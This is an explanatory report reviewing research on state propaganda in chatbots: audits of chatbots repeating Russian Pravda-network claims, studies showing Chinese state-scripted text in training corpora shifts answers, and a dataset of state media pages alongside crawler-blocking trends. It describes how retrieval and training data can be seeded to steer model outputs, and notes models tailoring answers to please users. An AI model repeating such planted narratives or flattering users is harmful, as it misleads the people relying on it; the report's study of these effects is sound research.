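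GDI reports that, among the answers that repeated a claim, 28 percent of Claude's and 48 percent of Mistral's stated it as true. That is about 25 of Claude's 128 total answers (20 percent) and 44 of Mistral's 128 (34 percent).

| Audit | Linked to a Russian source | Repeated the claim, with or without a caveat | Supported the claim or stated it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 12% (Pravda only) | 33% | not reported |
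| Alyukov and colleagues | 8% (Pravda only) | not reported | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 18% | not reported | not reported |
| Miller and colleagues | not reported | not reported | 17%, including claims treated as legitimate |
| GDI | not reported | 70% Claude, 71% Mistral | 20% Claude, 34% Mistral |
| Greene and Shapiro | rare | not reported | under 10% |

On the strictest measure, the results run from 5 to 34 percent, about half the original range. But it would be wrong to ignore caveats altogether. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention that official confirmation was missing until the sixth paragraph, and many readers would have stopped before then.

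Whether an audit counts false claims repeated with a disclaimer can change its result by several percentage points. In an earlier NewsGuard audit, from June 2024, 152 of 570 answers repeated a false claim outright and 29 repeated one with a disclaimer, according to Axios' *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*. NewsGuard counted both kinds and reported a rate of 32 percent, which would have been 27 percent without the disclaimed answers.

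### Which questions to ask

The wording of a question has a large effect on how often chatbots cite Russian state-attributed sources. ISD asked about each topic in three ways. Such sources appeared in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions, 18 percent of answers to questions that suggested a pro-Russian user, and 24 percent of answers to "malicious" questions that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. A malicious prompt might ask for sources on Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks in Europe, and a chatbot could find few outside Russian outlets.

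A question's subject matters at least as much. In the summer of 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots, based on 15 false claims that Russia, China or Iran had spread since the previous December. Half the questions were neutral and half were leading, and the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", a question about a historic site that Russia had shelled. The question was as leading as the one about Truth Social, but the attack was a major news event. GDI, by contrast, built its questions from topics it already knew to be data voids.

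Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, criticise earlier audits for using few questions and not explaining how they chose them. They wrote software that generates questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news reports about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, or about three per question from each model. They measured separately whether each answer agreed with a Kremlin narrative, whether it gave the Kremlin's view without correction, and whether it cited a known propaganda outlet. Fewer than 10 percent of answers to questions drawn from propaganda agreed with the narratives, and the rate was lower for questions drawn from the news.

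These results are compatible with GDI's, because a chatbot that often fails on a rare kind of question can still have a low overall failure rate. Suppose people ask chatbots a million questions about Ukraine in a month. Of these, 10,000 concern claims that only Russian sources have covered, and the chatbots repeat the claim in 70 percent of their answers to those questions. On the other 990,000 questions, they fail 1 percent of the time. That makes 7,000 failures in the first group and 9,900 in the second, which together are 1.7 percent of all answers.

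An auditor who tests only obscure claims will report that these chatbots repeat Russian propaganda 70 percent of the time, while one who samples from all questions will report 1.7 percent. Obscure claims would have to make up about 13 percent of questions for the overall rate to reach even 10 percent. The shares in this example are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

NewsGuard defends its difficult prompts as "a feature, not a bug", arguing that some people use chatbots to confirm what they already believe and that propagandists use them to write false stories in bulk. Sadeghi adds that Russian and Chinese state media have quoted chatbots' answers to make their claims look credible, so one bad answer can reach many people. Testing with hard questions also finds faults efficiently. In the example above, the obscure 1 percent of questions produces two-fifths of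 the failures, but a random sample of 1,000 questions would include only about ten of these obscure ones.

This is a good reason to ask chatbots hard questions, but it does not justify the 33 percent figure. NewsGuard says that its three kinds of prompt reflect the full range of real users, yet it weights them equally, which treats a third of users as propagandists. The resulting average measures neither the worst case nor what usually happens. Separate rates for each kind of prompt would be much more useful.

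Critics of adversarial testing argue that policy should rest on what users are likely to encounter. Alyukov and colleagues point out that a chatbot will repeat propaganda only if a user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards also fail. Google made a similar objection to NPR's test, calling the queries "rare". Greene and Shapiro's figure is the best available measure of how much Russian propaganda the public gets from chatbots.

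News-based questions only approximate what people ask chatbots, and a low average rate of repeated propaganda can hide much higher rates for some groups of users. According to Sadeghi, tests by the *Times* of London and a Nordic research centre found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic and the Nordic languages, which have fewer reliable sources to retrieve. ISD found little difference between languages, but it tested English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, all of which have large national presses. AI companies could settle much of this argument by publishing aggregate figures on what people ask, as Alyukov and colleagues propose.

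### Repeats and comparisons

Audits that ask each question only once can be unreliable, because chatbots generate a new answer every time. GDI asked Mistral Large about Volnoye eight times. Some answers said there was no evidence that Russia had taken the village, while others stated as fact that it had. Alyukov and colleagues ran the same prompts repeatedly and compared the answers in pairs. Gemini's answers disagreed on whether the false claim was true in 17 percent of pairs, compared with 3 or 4 percent for the other chatbots.

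Repeating questions does not make up for having too few, though. If GDI asked all its questions eight times, its 128 answers per model cover only 16 questions. Eight answers about one village give a good estimate of how a model responds about that village, but little evidence of how it responds about another.

A chatbot's failure rate should also be compared with that of search engines, which people would probably use instead. NPR checked whether the first page of search results offered anything relevant that did not simply repeat the false claim. Search engines failed this test more often than chatbots failed to challenge the claims. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the claims most of the time. So a chatbot that fails on a quarter of difficult questions may still be better than the search engines people used before.

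Researchers should also check whether the sources a chatbot cites support its answer. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) sets out a method that scores first the credibility of the sources and then whether they support the chatbot's statements. It tests each claim in two user roles, a fact-checker who wants to verify the claim and a believer who wants it confirmed, so researchers can report the effect of leading questions separately.

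### Separating search from training

Most of these audits tested chatbots that could search the web, so they are mainly evidence about retrieval. For example, Russia's Ministry of Defence claimed control of Volnoye in July 2026, and Mistral was repeating the claim by August, which is almost certainly too soon for the model to have learned it in training. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, attributes the Demos results to the manipulation of search results, which works "without touching the model at all".

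Sadeghi and Blachez attributed the Pravda network's success partly to the saturation of training data with propaganda, but their audit provides no evidence for that. Even an answer without links doesn't show that the model learned a claim in training, because it may have searched the web without citing its sources, as GDI found with Claude.

To tell whether a false claim came from web search or training, auditors can put the same questions to the same model with search on and off. If the claim appears only when search is on, the model got it from a web page. If it also appears with search off, the model may have learned it in training. But if the question was a leading one that contained the claim, a model that tends to agree with users may accept it even if the claim was not in its training data.

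Researchers could control for a model's general readiness to agree with false claims by also testing it on unpublished ones they invented. Suppose a model accepts 30 percent of the Russian claims with search on, 8 percent with search off, and 6 percent of the invented claims with search off. Most of the failures would then come from retrieval and most of the rest from the model's readiness to agree, while training on Russian text could account for about 2 percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take well over a thousand answers in each group, more than most of these auditors collected in total.

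Audits would also be more informative if they included Russian claims from both before and after the model's training cutoff. With search off, a model can only have learned the older ones. If it accepts the newer ones just as often, propaganda in its training data probably isn't why it accepts the older ones.

The Institute of the Estonian Language has run the half of the comparison with search off, but none of these auditors appears to have run both halves. Its benchmark tests 60 models in three languages with 75 questions on 14 Russian propaganda narratives, using neutral, biased and manipulative wordings, and scores each answer from 1 to 5. Anthropic's models scored highest, with Claude Fable 5 at 95.2 overall, and Mistral's were in the bottom third, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models*. Claude Opus 4.5, also an Anthropic model, graded the answers.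 Disinformation experts checked its grading, but a grader from a different company would have been a better choice.

The benchmark covers long-standing themes that Russia "uses in its strategic narratives", according to a description quoted in Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). It has little bearing on whether a model would accept a newly invented story, but it shows that models differ considerably even without search. Scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine* reports a similar result from a Ukrainian test, in which the most pro-Russian of 27 open models spread disinformation in nearly a third of its answers. Open models usually come without a search tool, so training is the most likely source of the difference.

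Chatbots may repeat Russian propaganda because of their post-training rather than because of propaganda in their pretraining data. The clearest example is Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex. An author in the Kyiv Independent asked six models about seven well-documented facts of the war, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86 percent of its Russian answers, which would be six out of seven, and refused to answer 86 percent of the questions in English. This sharp difference between languages looks more like a rule Yandex imposed than something the model learned from web text.

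## Chinese state-scripted news in training data and its effect on answers

The Pravda network publishes on its own websites and has to wait for crawlers to find them. The Chinese government distributes text much more effectively. Central propaganda officials send articles to newspapers across the country, which print them, and official phrases then spread to websites unrelated to news. In a May 2026 *Nature* paper, Waight and colleagues investigated whether this text reaches language models and changes their answers.

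The researchers could not retrain a commercial model without state-scripted text, so they divided the problem into six studies. They first searched a public corpus and found such text there. Commercial models might not have trained on it, so they tested whether those models could recite it. A model might recite a slogan without answering political questions differently, so they next trained a small open model on scripted news and measured the change in its answers. Small models may behave differently from ChatGPT, so they looked for the same effect in commercial models, using their own questions and then questions from real users. Because China might be a special case, they also compared 37 other countries.

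The researchers concede that each result has other possible explanations, but they argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

### Scripted text in a public corpus

Waight and colleagues use "state-coordinated media" to mean news text that a state scripts or selects, whoever publishes it. The larger of their two collections contains 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers in China printed between 2012 and 2022 on the orders of the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. Some of the same researchers identified these articles in an earlier study by tracing newspaper text back to government scripts. The other collection contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and supplies approved news.

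They compared both collections with the 189 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl. They counted two documents as a match if their similarity, based on shared five-word sequences, was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check this threshold, two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 percent of these pairs involved copying, from each other or from a common source, rather than coincidence. The other put the figure at 95 percent.

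About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese corpus. Among documents that mentioned a political leader or institution, between 3 and 24 percent matched, depending on which one, while documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the average rate. The political rates matter more because a model learns about the Communist Party mainly from documents that mention it.

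The researchers also say that the matched documents outnumber those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1, and they repeat the figure in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their summary for general readers in Good Authority. This comparison is lopsided because it counts state text wherever someone has copied it, but counts Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text with the same matching method, they found it in 0.13 percent of documents. By that fairer measure, state-coordinated text is about 12 times as common, still a large difference for two collections of similar size.

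### Where the matching documents came from

Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from a Chinese government web address or from one of 3,383 Chinese news websites on the researchers' list, compared with nearly 8 percent of documents in the whole Chinese corpus. The ten sites with the most matches include those of the Xinhua news agency and the central government, but also those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction. Together they supplied about 21,000 matched documents, less than 1 percent of the total.

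The 12 percent figure is probably too low, because the list must have missed some official and news sites. But even if the true figure were twice as high, three-quarters of the matched documents would still have come from other kinds of sites.

Most of these documents share passages with a state-coordinated article rather than reprinting it, often on a page that combines unrelated content. Waight and colleagues think that some of the matches come from newspapers' copies of the scripts, but that more of them probably come from standard official language spreading across the Chinese internet. News outlets outside China may also contribute matches by quoting scripted articles.

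State-scripted text is hard to filter out. A blocklist of government and news sites would have missed nearly nine in ten matched documents. Removing duplicates does not solve the problem either, because a company web page with one paragraph of Party language is not a near-copy of any other page. CulturaX still contained 3.1 million matching documents after deduplication.

A match is evidence of shared wording, not of agreement, since a document that quotes an official statement to criticise it could also match. But the two collections contain only part of what the Chinese state writes. When the researchers searched a sample of the corpus for text from 7.2 million Xinhua articles and about 90,000 transcripts of the state broadcaster's evening news, they found a higher match rate.

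### What commercial models can recite

The researchers then tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Because models mostly memorise text they have seen many times, the researchers picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from the rest of the corpus, and 1,000 typical of ordinary Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a continuation as memorised if changing fewer than 40 percent of the characters would turn it into the real ending.

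By this measure, the models had memorised between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, at least as high a share as for the ordinary phrases. The threshold is fairly generous, but about half of the matches still counted when the researchers halved it.

Waight and colleagues tested whether official Chinese is so formulaic that a model could guess how a phrase ends. They counted how many different ways each phrase's opening continued in a sample of 9.5 million web documents. The state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones. Only 6 percent of them had a single continuation, compared with 44 percent of the ordinary phrases, many of which were website boilerplate such as notices that an article represents only its author's views.

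The models could still have learned the slogans from the many unrelated sites that use them, without training on a complete scripted article, so the researchers also tested longer passages. They took 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three consecutive sentences at random from each, and gave the models the first half of that passage. The five models had 50 successes in total, on 37 different passages. For example, given the start of a report about an interest rate cut by China's central bank in May 2015, three models supplied the new lending and deposit rates, 5.1 and 2.25 percent, in nearly the report's own words.

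The test succeeded in just 50 of about 32,000 attempts, but it was meant only to show that some of this text was in the training data. It does not measure how much, and companies' own filters may have removed a larger or smaller share than CulturaX's filters did.

The team later repeated the phrase test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, newer and larger models had memorised more. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. The researchers allowed the newer models longer answers, searched the whole answer for the best match instead of comparing only its opening, and told them to continue the text without commenting on it. These changes applied to both kinds of phrase, though, and models still completed state phrases more often than ordinary ones.

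### Training a small model on scripted news

The third study is the only one in which the researchers controlled what a model learned. They used Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta whose original training data included very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining in three separate runs, each with a different set of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from Chinese newspapers that the state also controls, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
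- general web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, after removing any that resembled state-coordinated text

Each version then went through the same short post-training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a Llama model that had received only the post-training, and judged which were more favourable to the Chinese government. The version given 6,400 scripted articles produced the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the extra documents had made no difference.

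The other two sets of documents, Chinese web pages and unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, also made the answers more favourable, but by less than the scripted news did. The larger effect of scripted news therefore cannot be explained only by training on more Chinese text or on articles from state-controlled newspapers.

The matching used topics as broad as "local politics", so the scripted articles may have mentioned Xi Jinping or Party congresses more often than the unscripted ones. Some of the extra effect could therefore come from the articles' subject matter rather than the government's wording.

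The 80 percent figure also doesn't measure how large the differences were, because a slightly warmer answer counts the same as a complete reversal. Some differences were large. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages said that it was, but the version trained on scripted news said that China was a democracy. The contrast was less clear in other answers. Asked whether local elections were fair, the version trained on web pages said that they were and wrongly described China's electoral system as multi-party, while the version trained on unscripted news mentioned several problems.

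The experiment almost certainly exaggerates the effect that the same articles would have in a commercial model. The 6,400 articles contained at most 3.3 million tokens, very little by the standards of pretraining, but the model was trained on nothing else during that stage. In CulturaX, only about one Chinese document in 60 matched state-coordinated text. The model was also trained on the scripted news last, and later text tends to have more influence. Translating the example answers used in post-training into Chinese reduced the effect of the scripted news, and commercial developers presumably do some of their post-training in Chinese.

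The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, so the effect is not limited to Llama 2. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, and that it does so more than similar text, but not how much scripted news has shifted ChatGPT's answers.

The effect also depended on the language of the question. It was strongest in simplified Chinese, which the training articles used, weaker in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and weaker still in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers changed less than Chinese ones. The researchers could therefore look for signs that commercial models had learned from Chinese state media by checking whether they described the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English.

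### Asking the same question in Chinese and English

The fourth study tested this prediction on GPT-3.5. The researchers asked it 70 questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, once in each language. They translated the answers into the same language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable one in each pair without knowing which was which. The assistants picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time. The researchers had registered the design in advance, which makes it less likely that they chose an analysis afterwards to strengthen the result.

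The study also included 191 questions that were not about China. For these, the assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language version 52.8 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that GPT-3.5 is more positive about everything when it writes in Chinese.

The researchers then used language models as judges to test more models with 828 questions about six countries. On China, the Chinese-language answer was more favourable 69 percent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 73 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude 3 Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, as expected if they had learned from Chinese coverage of friendly governments. There was no clear pattern for Britain and the United States. Claude Opus judged the Claude answers and GPT-4o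 judged the GPT answers, which is a weakness, but correcting the results with a sample of human ratings barely changed them.

In the fifth study, Waight and colleagues used questions that people had actually asked, because questions written by researchers might be different. They took 822 questions mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The commercial models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on artificial wording. The result doesn't estimate how often users encounter the slant, because the researchers selected the questions by keyword.

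The slant may also spread through text that people ask models to write. Half of the political requests in the researchers' Chinese-language sample of ChatGPT conversations were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document, while only 30 percent were for information or an opinion. Some of this writing may end up on the web, where the next crawl can collect it, but nobody has measured how much does.

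### Comparing 37 countries

If media control is the cause, the same gap between languages should appear in other countries that restrict their press. To test this, the researchers needed languages spoken mostly in one country, since a government cannot control much of what people write in Spanish or Arabic. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their language's speakers. The sample leaves out Russia because too many Russian speakers live elsewhere, so the study provides no evidence about Russian media.

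Researchers asked four models 134 questions about each country's leaders, institutions and politics, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less free the press, the more the answers in the national language favoured the government. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

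Press freedom correlates with wealth and the amount of text available online, among other things, and these could explain the pattern instead. For example, a model that writes poor Turkmen might fall back on bland, polite answers. The researchers tested this by asking about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, and the pattern did not appear. When they returned to questions about each language's own country and replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the language of comparison, the pattern held, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. So the cause is specific to answers about the government of the language's own country.

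However, Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that competition between news outlets creates demand for negative news. Some of the difference between Turkmenistan and Norway could therefore reflect how critical Norwegian newspapers are of Norwegian politicians, which would still be an effect of media systems on models, but not an effect of propaganda.

### Results with newer models

Companies had retired most of the models in the paper by the time it came out, so the team repeated three of the studies on models available in spring 2026. All nine models in the new language comparison, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, according to *Model Audit*. The results for other countries also held. Good Authority's chart of GPT-5.5's answers covers 38 countries because the team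 added China as a reference point.

The newer audits' numbers are not directly comparable with those in the paper because the audits handle refusals differently. The original method treated a refusal as an answer, which usually lost to a substantive reply in the other language. The newer audits drop any question that a model refused in either language, which removes far more questions for some models than for others. *Cross-National Audit* reports that, in the comparison between countries, GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent of questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent. If models refuse mainly the most sensitive questions, results from the remaining ones may understate or overstate the difference between languages.

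DeepSeek V4 Pro also illustrates a weakness of comparing a model's Chinese answers with its English ones. Its English answers about China were already strongly pro-government, describing the political system with the official phrase "whole-process people's democracy". Its Chinese answers were therefore the more favourable ones only 59 percent of the time, which could make it look like one of the more balanced models. *Cross-Model Audit* compared different models' answers in the same language and combined the results into a single ranking. DeepSeek was the most pro-China model in both languages, with about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the more favourable answer.

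A gap between languages is therefore evidence that something differs between them, but it does not measure how slanted a model is. A developer could close the gap by translating every question into English before the model answers, or by training the model to answer consistently across languages. As the researchers point out, neither would remove the influence of institutions on the training data.

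DeepSeek's slant probably comes mainly from the Chinese rules on what models may say, which its developer, a Chinese company, must follow. The gaps in American models are better evidence of the effect of training data because the Chinese government does not regulate their developers.

### Other explanations

The most plausible benign explanation is that people who write in Chinese have, on average, a better opinion of the Chinese government than people who write in English. A model trained on text from both groups would reflect this even without state-scripted news. The third study partly supports this explanation, because training on ordinary web pages also made Llama more favourable to the government, even after the researchers removed pages that resembled state text.

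But because of censorship and self-censorship, neither the Chinese web nor the web pages in the experiment are a fair sample of Chinese opinion. The result could reflect sincere support for the government, censorship, or both, and the six studies don't distinguish between these explanations. This matters to developers because they can try to filter out scripted news, but filtering can't restore articles that censorship kept from being published.

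English is not a neutral standard either. A post on the blog flyingpenguin, one of the few published criticisms of the paper, argues that the paper's criteria apply equally to American national narratives in English-language sources. Its main example is the flattering story Americans tell about George Washington and slavery. But historians can and do contradict that story in English, and no government department sends newspapers a text to print. Still, when a model's answers are more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, the comparison doesn't show which are closer to the truth. English-language coverage of China may be too harsh, which may explain some of the gap.

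Models might also adapt their answers to who the user seems to be. Someone who asks about Xi Jinping in Chinese is more likely to live in China, and a model that has learned to please its users may answer accordingly. The comparison of 37 countries counts somewhat against this. If models simply flattered people about their own country, they should do so in Norwegian and Danish too, but they don't. Models could still have learned that readers in some countries expect praise of the government and readers in others expect criticism, but the most likely source of that pattern is again the text each country produces.

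Finally, companies may treat languages differently in post-training, for example by hiring raters in different countries or being more cautious about political criticism in some markets. Outsiders cannot check this for GPT-4o or Claude. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a similar pattern appears in several companies' models and across dozens of languages, many of them commercially unimportant.

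Together, the studies provide strong evidence that state control of the media affects commercial models' answers, but weaker evidence that scripted news in particular does. Scripted text is in at least some of these models' training data and can shift a small model's answers, but the researchers have no estimate of how much of the gap in ChatGPT's or Claude's answers it causes.

Some accounts of the paper make stronger claims. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, advised readers to expect their chatbots "to parrot propaganda". But the studies of commercial models measured which of two answers was more favourable, not whether either was false, and a Chinese answer can be the more favourable one and still be critical.

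### Intent, and where the effect should be strongest

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been unintended. Newspapers had printed nearly all the scripted articles before ChatGPT came out, which supports this view. The officials who wrote the scripts were trying to influence Chinese newspaper readers.

In Good Authority, the researchers write that governments have every reason to try to influence chatbots deliberately through training data in future, "if they are not already". Christian Daily International's *China's propaganda is already shaping what AI tells the world*, from August 2026, claims that China already exports AI training data to embed Communist Party narratives in foreign chatbots. It cites the more favourable answers that chatbots give in Chinese. Those answers don't show that China planned the effect, and the six studies trace it to ordinary web pages,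 not to exported datasets.

The researchers expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a large volume of text on a subject, expresses the main ideas in consistent wording that a model can easily pick up, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and concentrated in one country. These conditions are not specific to propaganda. In a smaller test of official vaccination schedules, which differ between countries, the researchers found signs that public health agencies influence models in the same way, particularly when a country's language is used mainly in that country.

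China may meet the first two conditions better than any other state, but Chinese text is not scarce. CulturaX alone contains 189 million Chinese documents. A government that controls the press in a small language could have more influence over models' answers in that language than China has over answers in Chinese, while publishing far less. That influence would reach fewer people, unless it carried over into other languages as it did with the scripted news in the Llama experiment. Testing this would require collections of other governments' output, such as the 118 million state media articles that Li and colleagues have gathered from 136 countries.

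## State media from 136 countries, and what happens when publishers block crawlers

For most countries, nobody has a collection of scripted news like the one Waight and colleagues used for China. Li and colleagues therefore used a simpler method that works for many countries at once, searching two large training corpora for pages from state media websites. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, came out in October 2026 and contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

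The list of outlets comes from State Media Monitor, a database that researchers revise every year. They assess whether the state provides most of an outlet's money, whether it owns the outlet or controls who runs it, and whether it shapes what the outlet reports. They then give the outlet one of the seven labels defined in State Media Monitor's *The World's State and Public Media Database* (2026). Li and colleagues merged the three labels for outlets whose editorial line the state controls into "controlled", and the other four into "independent". Al Jazeera therefore counts as controlled and the BBC as independent.

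Li and colleagues had a language model suggest web addresses for each outlet and checked them by hand, which gave them 1,183 addresses. They then extracted every page from those sites in FineWeb, which covers English crawls from 2013 to mid-2025, and FineWeb2, which covers other languages up to mid-2024. These pages had already passed the corpora's filters, so they are better evidence of what models learn from than pages in Common Crawl's raw archive. But the method misses state text on other sites. State media sites account for 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages in FineWeb2, far below the share that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX by matching the text itself.

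The 118 million articles also include many repeats from one crawl to the next. The 79 million English articles come from only 21 million web addresses.

The United States has the most English pages, 15.7 million, followed by Russia with 8.26 million. Australia, Britain and Canada have 18 million combined, China has 2.35 million, and Ukraine has 160,000. Li and colleagues took facts from English articles by Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled outlets and sorted them into 1,476 topics. More than 1,100 of those topics contained only facts from Russian outlets. Ukraine's private newspapers, which the dataset leaves out, presumably fill some of that gap.

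### Nine million American pages

About 9.2 million of the American pages, or 58.3 percent, come from the US Agency for Global Media (USAGM), the federal agency that runs Voice of America and funds Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia. State Media Monitor classified the agency as independent through 2024 and as controlled from 2025. Under the 2024 labels, the United States would have had no controlled English-language pages. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, which makes the United States the largest source of such pages in their data, ahead of Russia.

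There were good reasons for the change. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 the Trump administration put almost all of Voice of America's staff on leave and ended grants to Radio Free Asia. The October 2026 version of State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) also cites an NPR report that the executive overseeing Voice of America's Persian service had urged editors not to book guests who might criticise Trump.

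The events behind the new label are not evidence about an article from 2016. Nearly all of the 9.2 million pages predate those events, because the English corpus ends a few months after the cuts. The label also covers Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia, separate non-profit companies that need their own assessments, according to State Media Monitor.

The old label was debatable too. Victoria University of Wellington's *Trump silences the Voice of America* (2025) notes that the agency's outlets carried government-mandated editorials but, unlike state-controlled media, had editorial systems that gave them protection from interference.

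Other labels change too. In 2026 State Media Monitor moved Spain's RTVE from controlled to independent, and moved two Indonesian broadcasters back to controlled a year after upgrading them. A single relabeling can change the overall shares. According to the dataset's country figures, controlled outlets supplied about 58 percent of all English state media pages from 2013 to 2025, but that share would be about 46 percent if USAGM still had its 2024 label.

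### Why the controlled share rose to 93 percent

State media make up a small and shrinking part of the English corpus. Their share of all pages was 0.36 percent in 2013, peaked at about 0.6 percent in early 2017 and fell to 0.19 percent in 2025. Of the state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 to 93 percent. Li and colleagues still found an increase from 33 to 82 percent when they used the 2022 labels, so the American reclassification explains little of this rise.

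The controlled share can rise this much even if controlled outlets publish nothing new. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 state media pages, 400 from controlled outlets and 600 from independent ones. The independent outlets then block the crawler, and all but 30 of their pages disappear from the next crawl. The same 400 controlled pages now make up 93 percent of the 430 that remain.

The share of English state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 to 93 percent, mainly because independent broadcasters nearly disappeared from the crawls. The percentages imply that the first crawl in the dataset had roughly 300,000 English pages from controlled outlets and 470,000 from independent ones, while the last had about 350,000 and 21,000. As a share of all English pages, controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent, and they were more than twice as common in early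 2017.

Li and colleagues identify two turning points. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady, so that increase came from new material. They date the later jump to late 2024. It came from a several-fold fall in independent pages, which they attribute to publishers opting out of crawling.

They infer this from page counts. Their figures for individual crawls show that much of the increase came earlier than they say. The controlled share rose from 70 to 81 percent around the start of 2024, and from 85 to 91 percent between February and March 2025.

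The first of these steps fits the opt-out explanation well. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, used archived robots.txt files to track which news sites disallowed crawlers. The share of reputable sites that disallowed CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, rose from 5 percent in September 2023 to 33 percent in January 2024. In early 2025 the share stayed at about 48 percent. But Australia, Britain and Canada supply more than half of the independent English pages, so a decision by one or two large broadcasters could still have caused the second step.

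### Which sites block AI crawlers

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined the largest websites in three training corpora. By April 2024, nearly 45 percent of the text from news sites came from sites that fully blocked at least one AI or archive crawler, up from 3 percent a year earlier. They predicted that corpora which respected these restrictions would shift away from news, forums and social media towards the websites of businesses and other organisations.

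Blocking has since become normal for large news publishers. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that 79 percent of nearly 100 top British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler. The BBC blocked every AI crawler in the test. Search Engine Journal reported that Common Crawl's CCBot was the most widely blocked training crawler, at 75 percent. Smaller publishers block less. In IPTC's tracker of about 500 publishers, *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, 41 percent disallow CCBot and half block no AI crawler.

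News publishers are unusual, because few other sites opt out. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) covers 3.4 million sites in five European countries and reports opt-out rates from 0.7 percent in Germany to 3.8 percent in the Czech Republic. Many of these opt-outs were defaults that a web platform had chosen for its customers. The rates are slightly too low, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl and so left out sites that block its crawler.

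Reliable news sites are also much more likely than unreliable ones to opt out of AI crawling. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60 percent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. The real gap may be smaller, because some sites block crawlers at the server without listing them in robots.txt. When the researchers' crawler identified itself as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group blocked it.

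A similar shift has occurred within FineWeb. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that sources rated highly for factual reporting supplied 0.46 percent of the dataset's tokens in 2020 and 0.26 percent in 2025. They do not claim that blocking caused the fall. The share of text that a classifier rated as educational rose slightly, so they did not find a general decline in quality.

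Blocking crawlers does not remove a publisher's articles from older crawls. A developer who uses every crawl since 2013 still gets the BBC's articles from 2015, so the full corpus is much less lopsided than the latest crawl. The imbalance is worst for recent events, which are also the ones propagandists focus on.

### Small languages

State media supply a far larger share of the available text in some small languages than in English. They account for 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, 8.3 percent of the Turkmen pages and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian pages. Russian and Chinese state outlets publish much more, but they account for only 1.0 and 0.2 percent of the pages in their languages because there is so much other text in Russian and Chinese.

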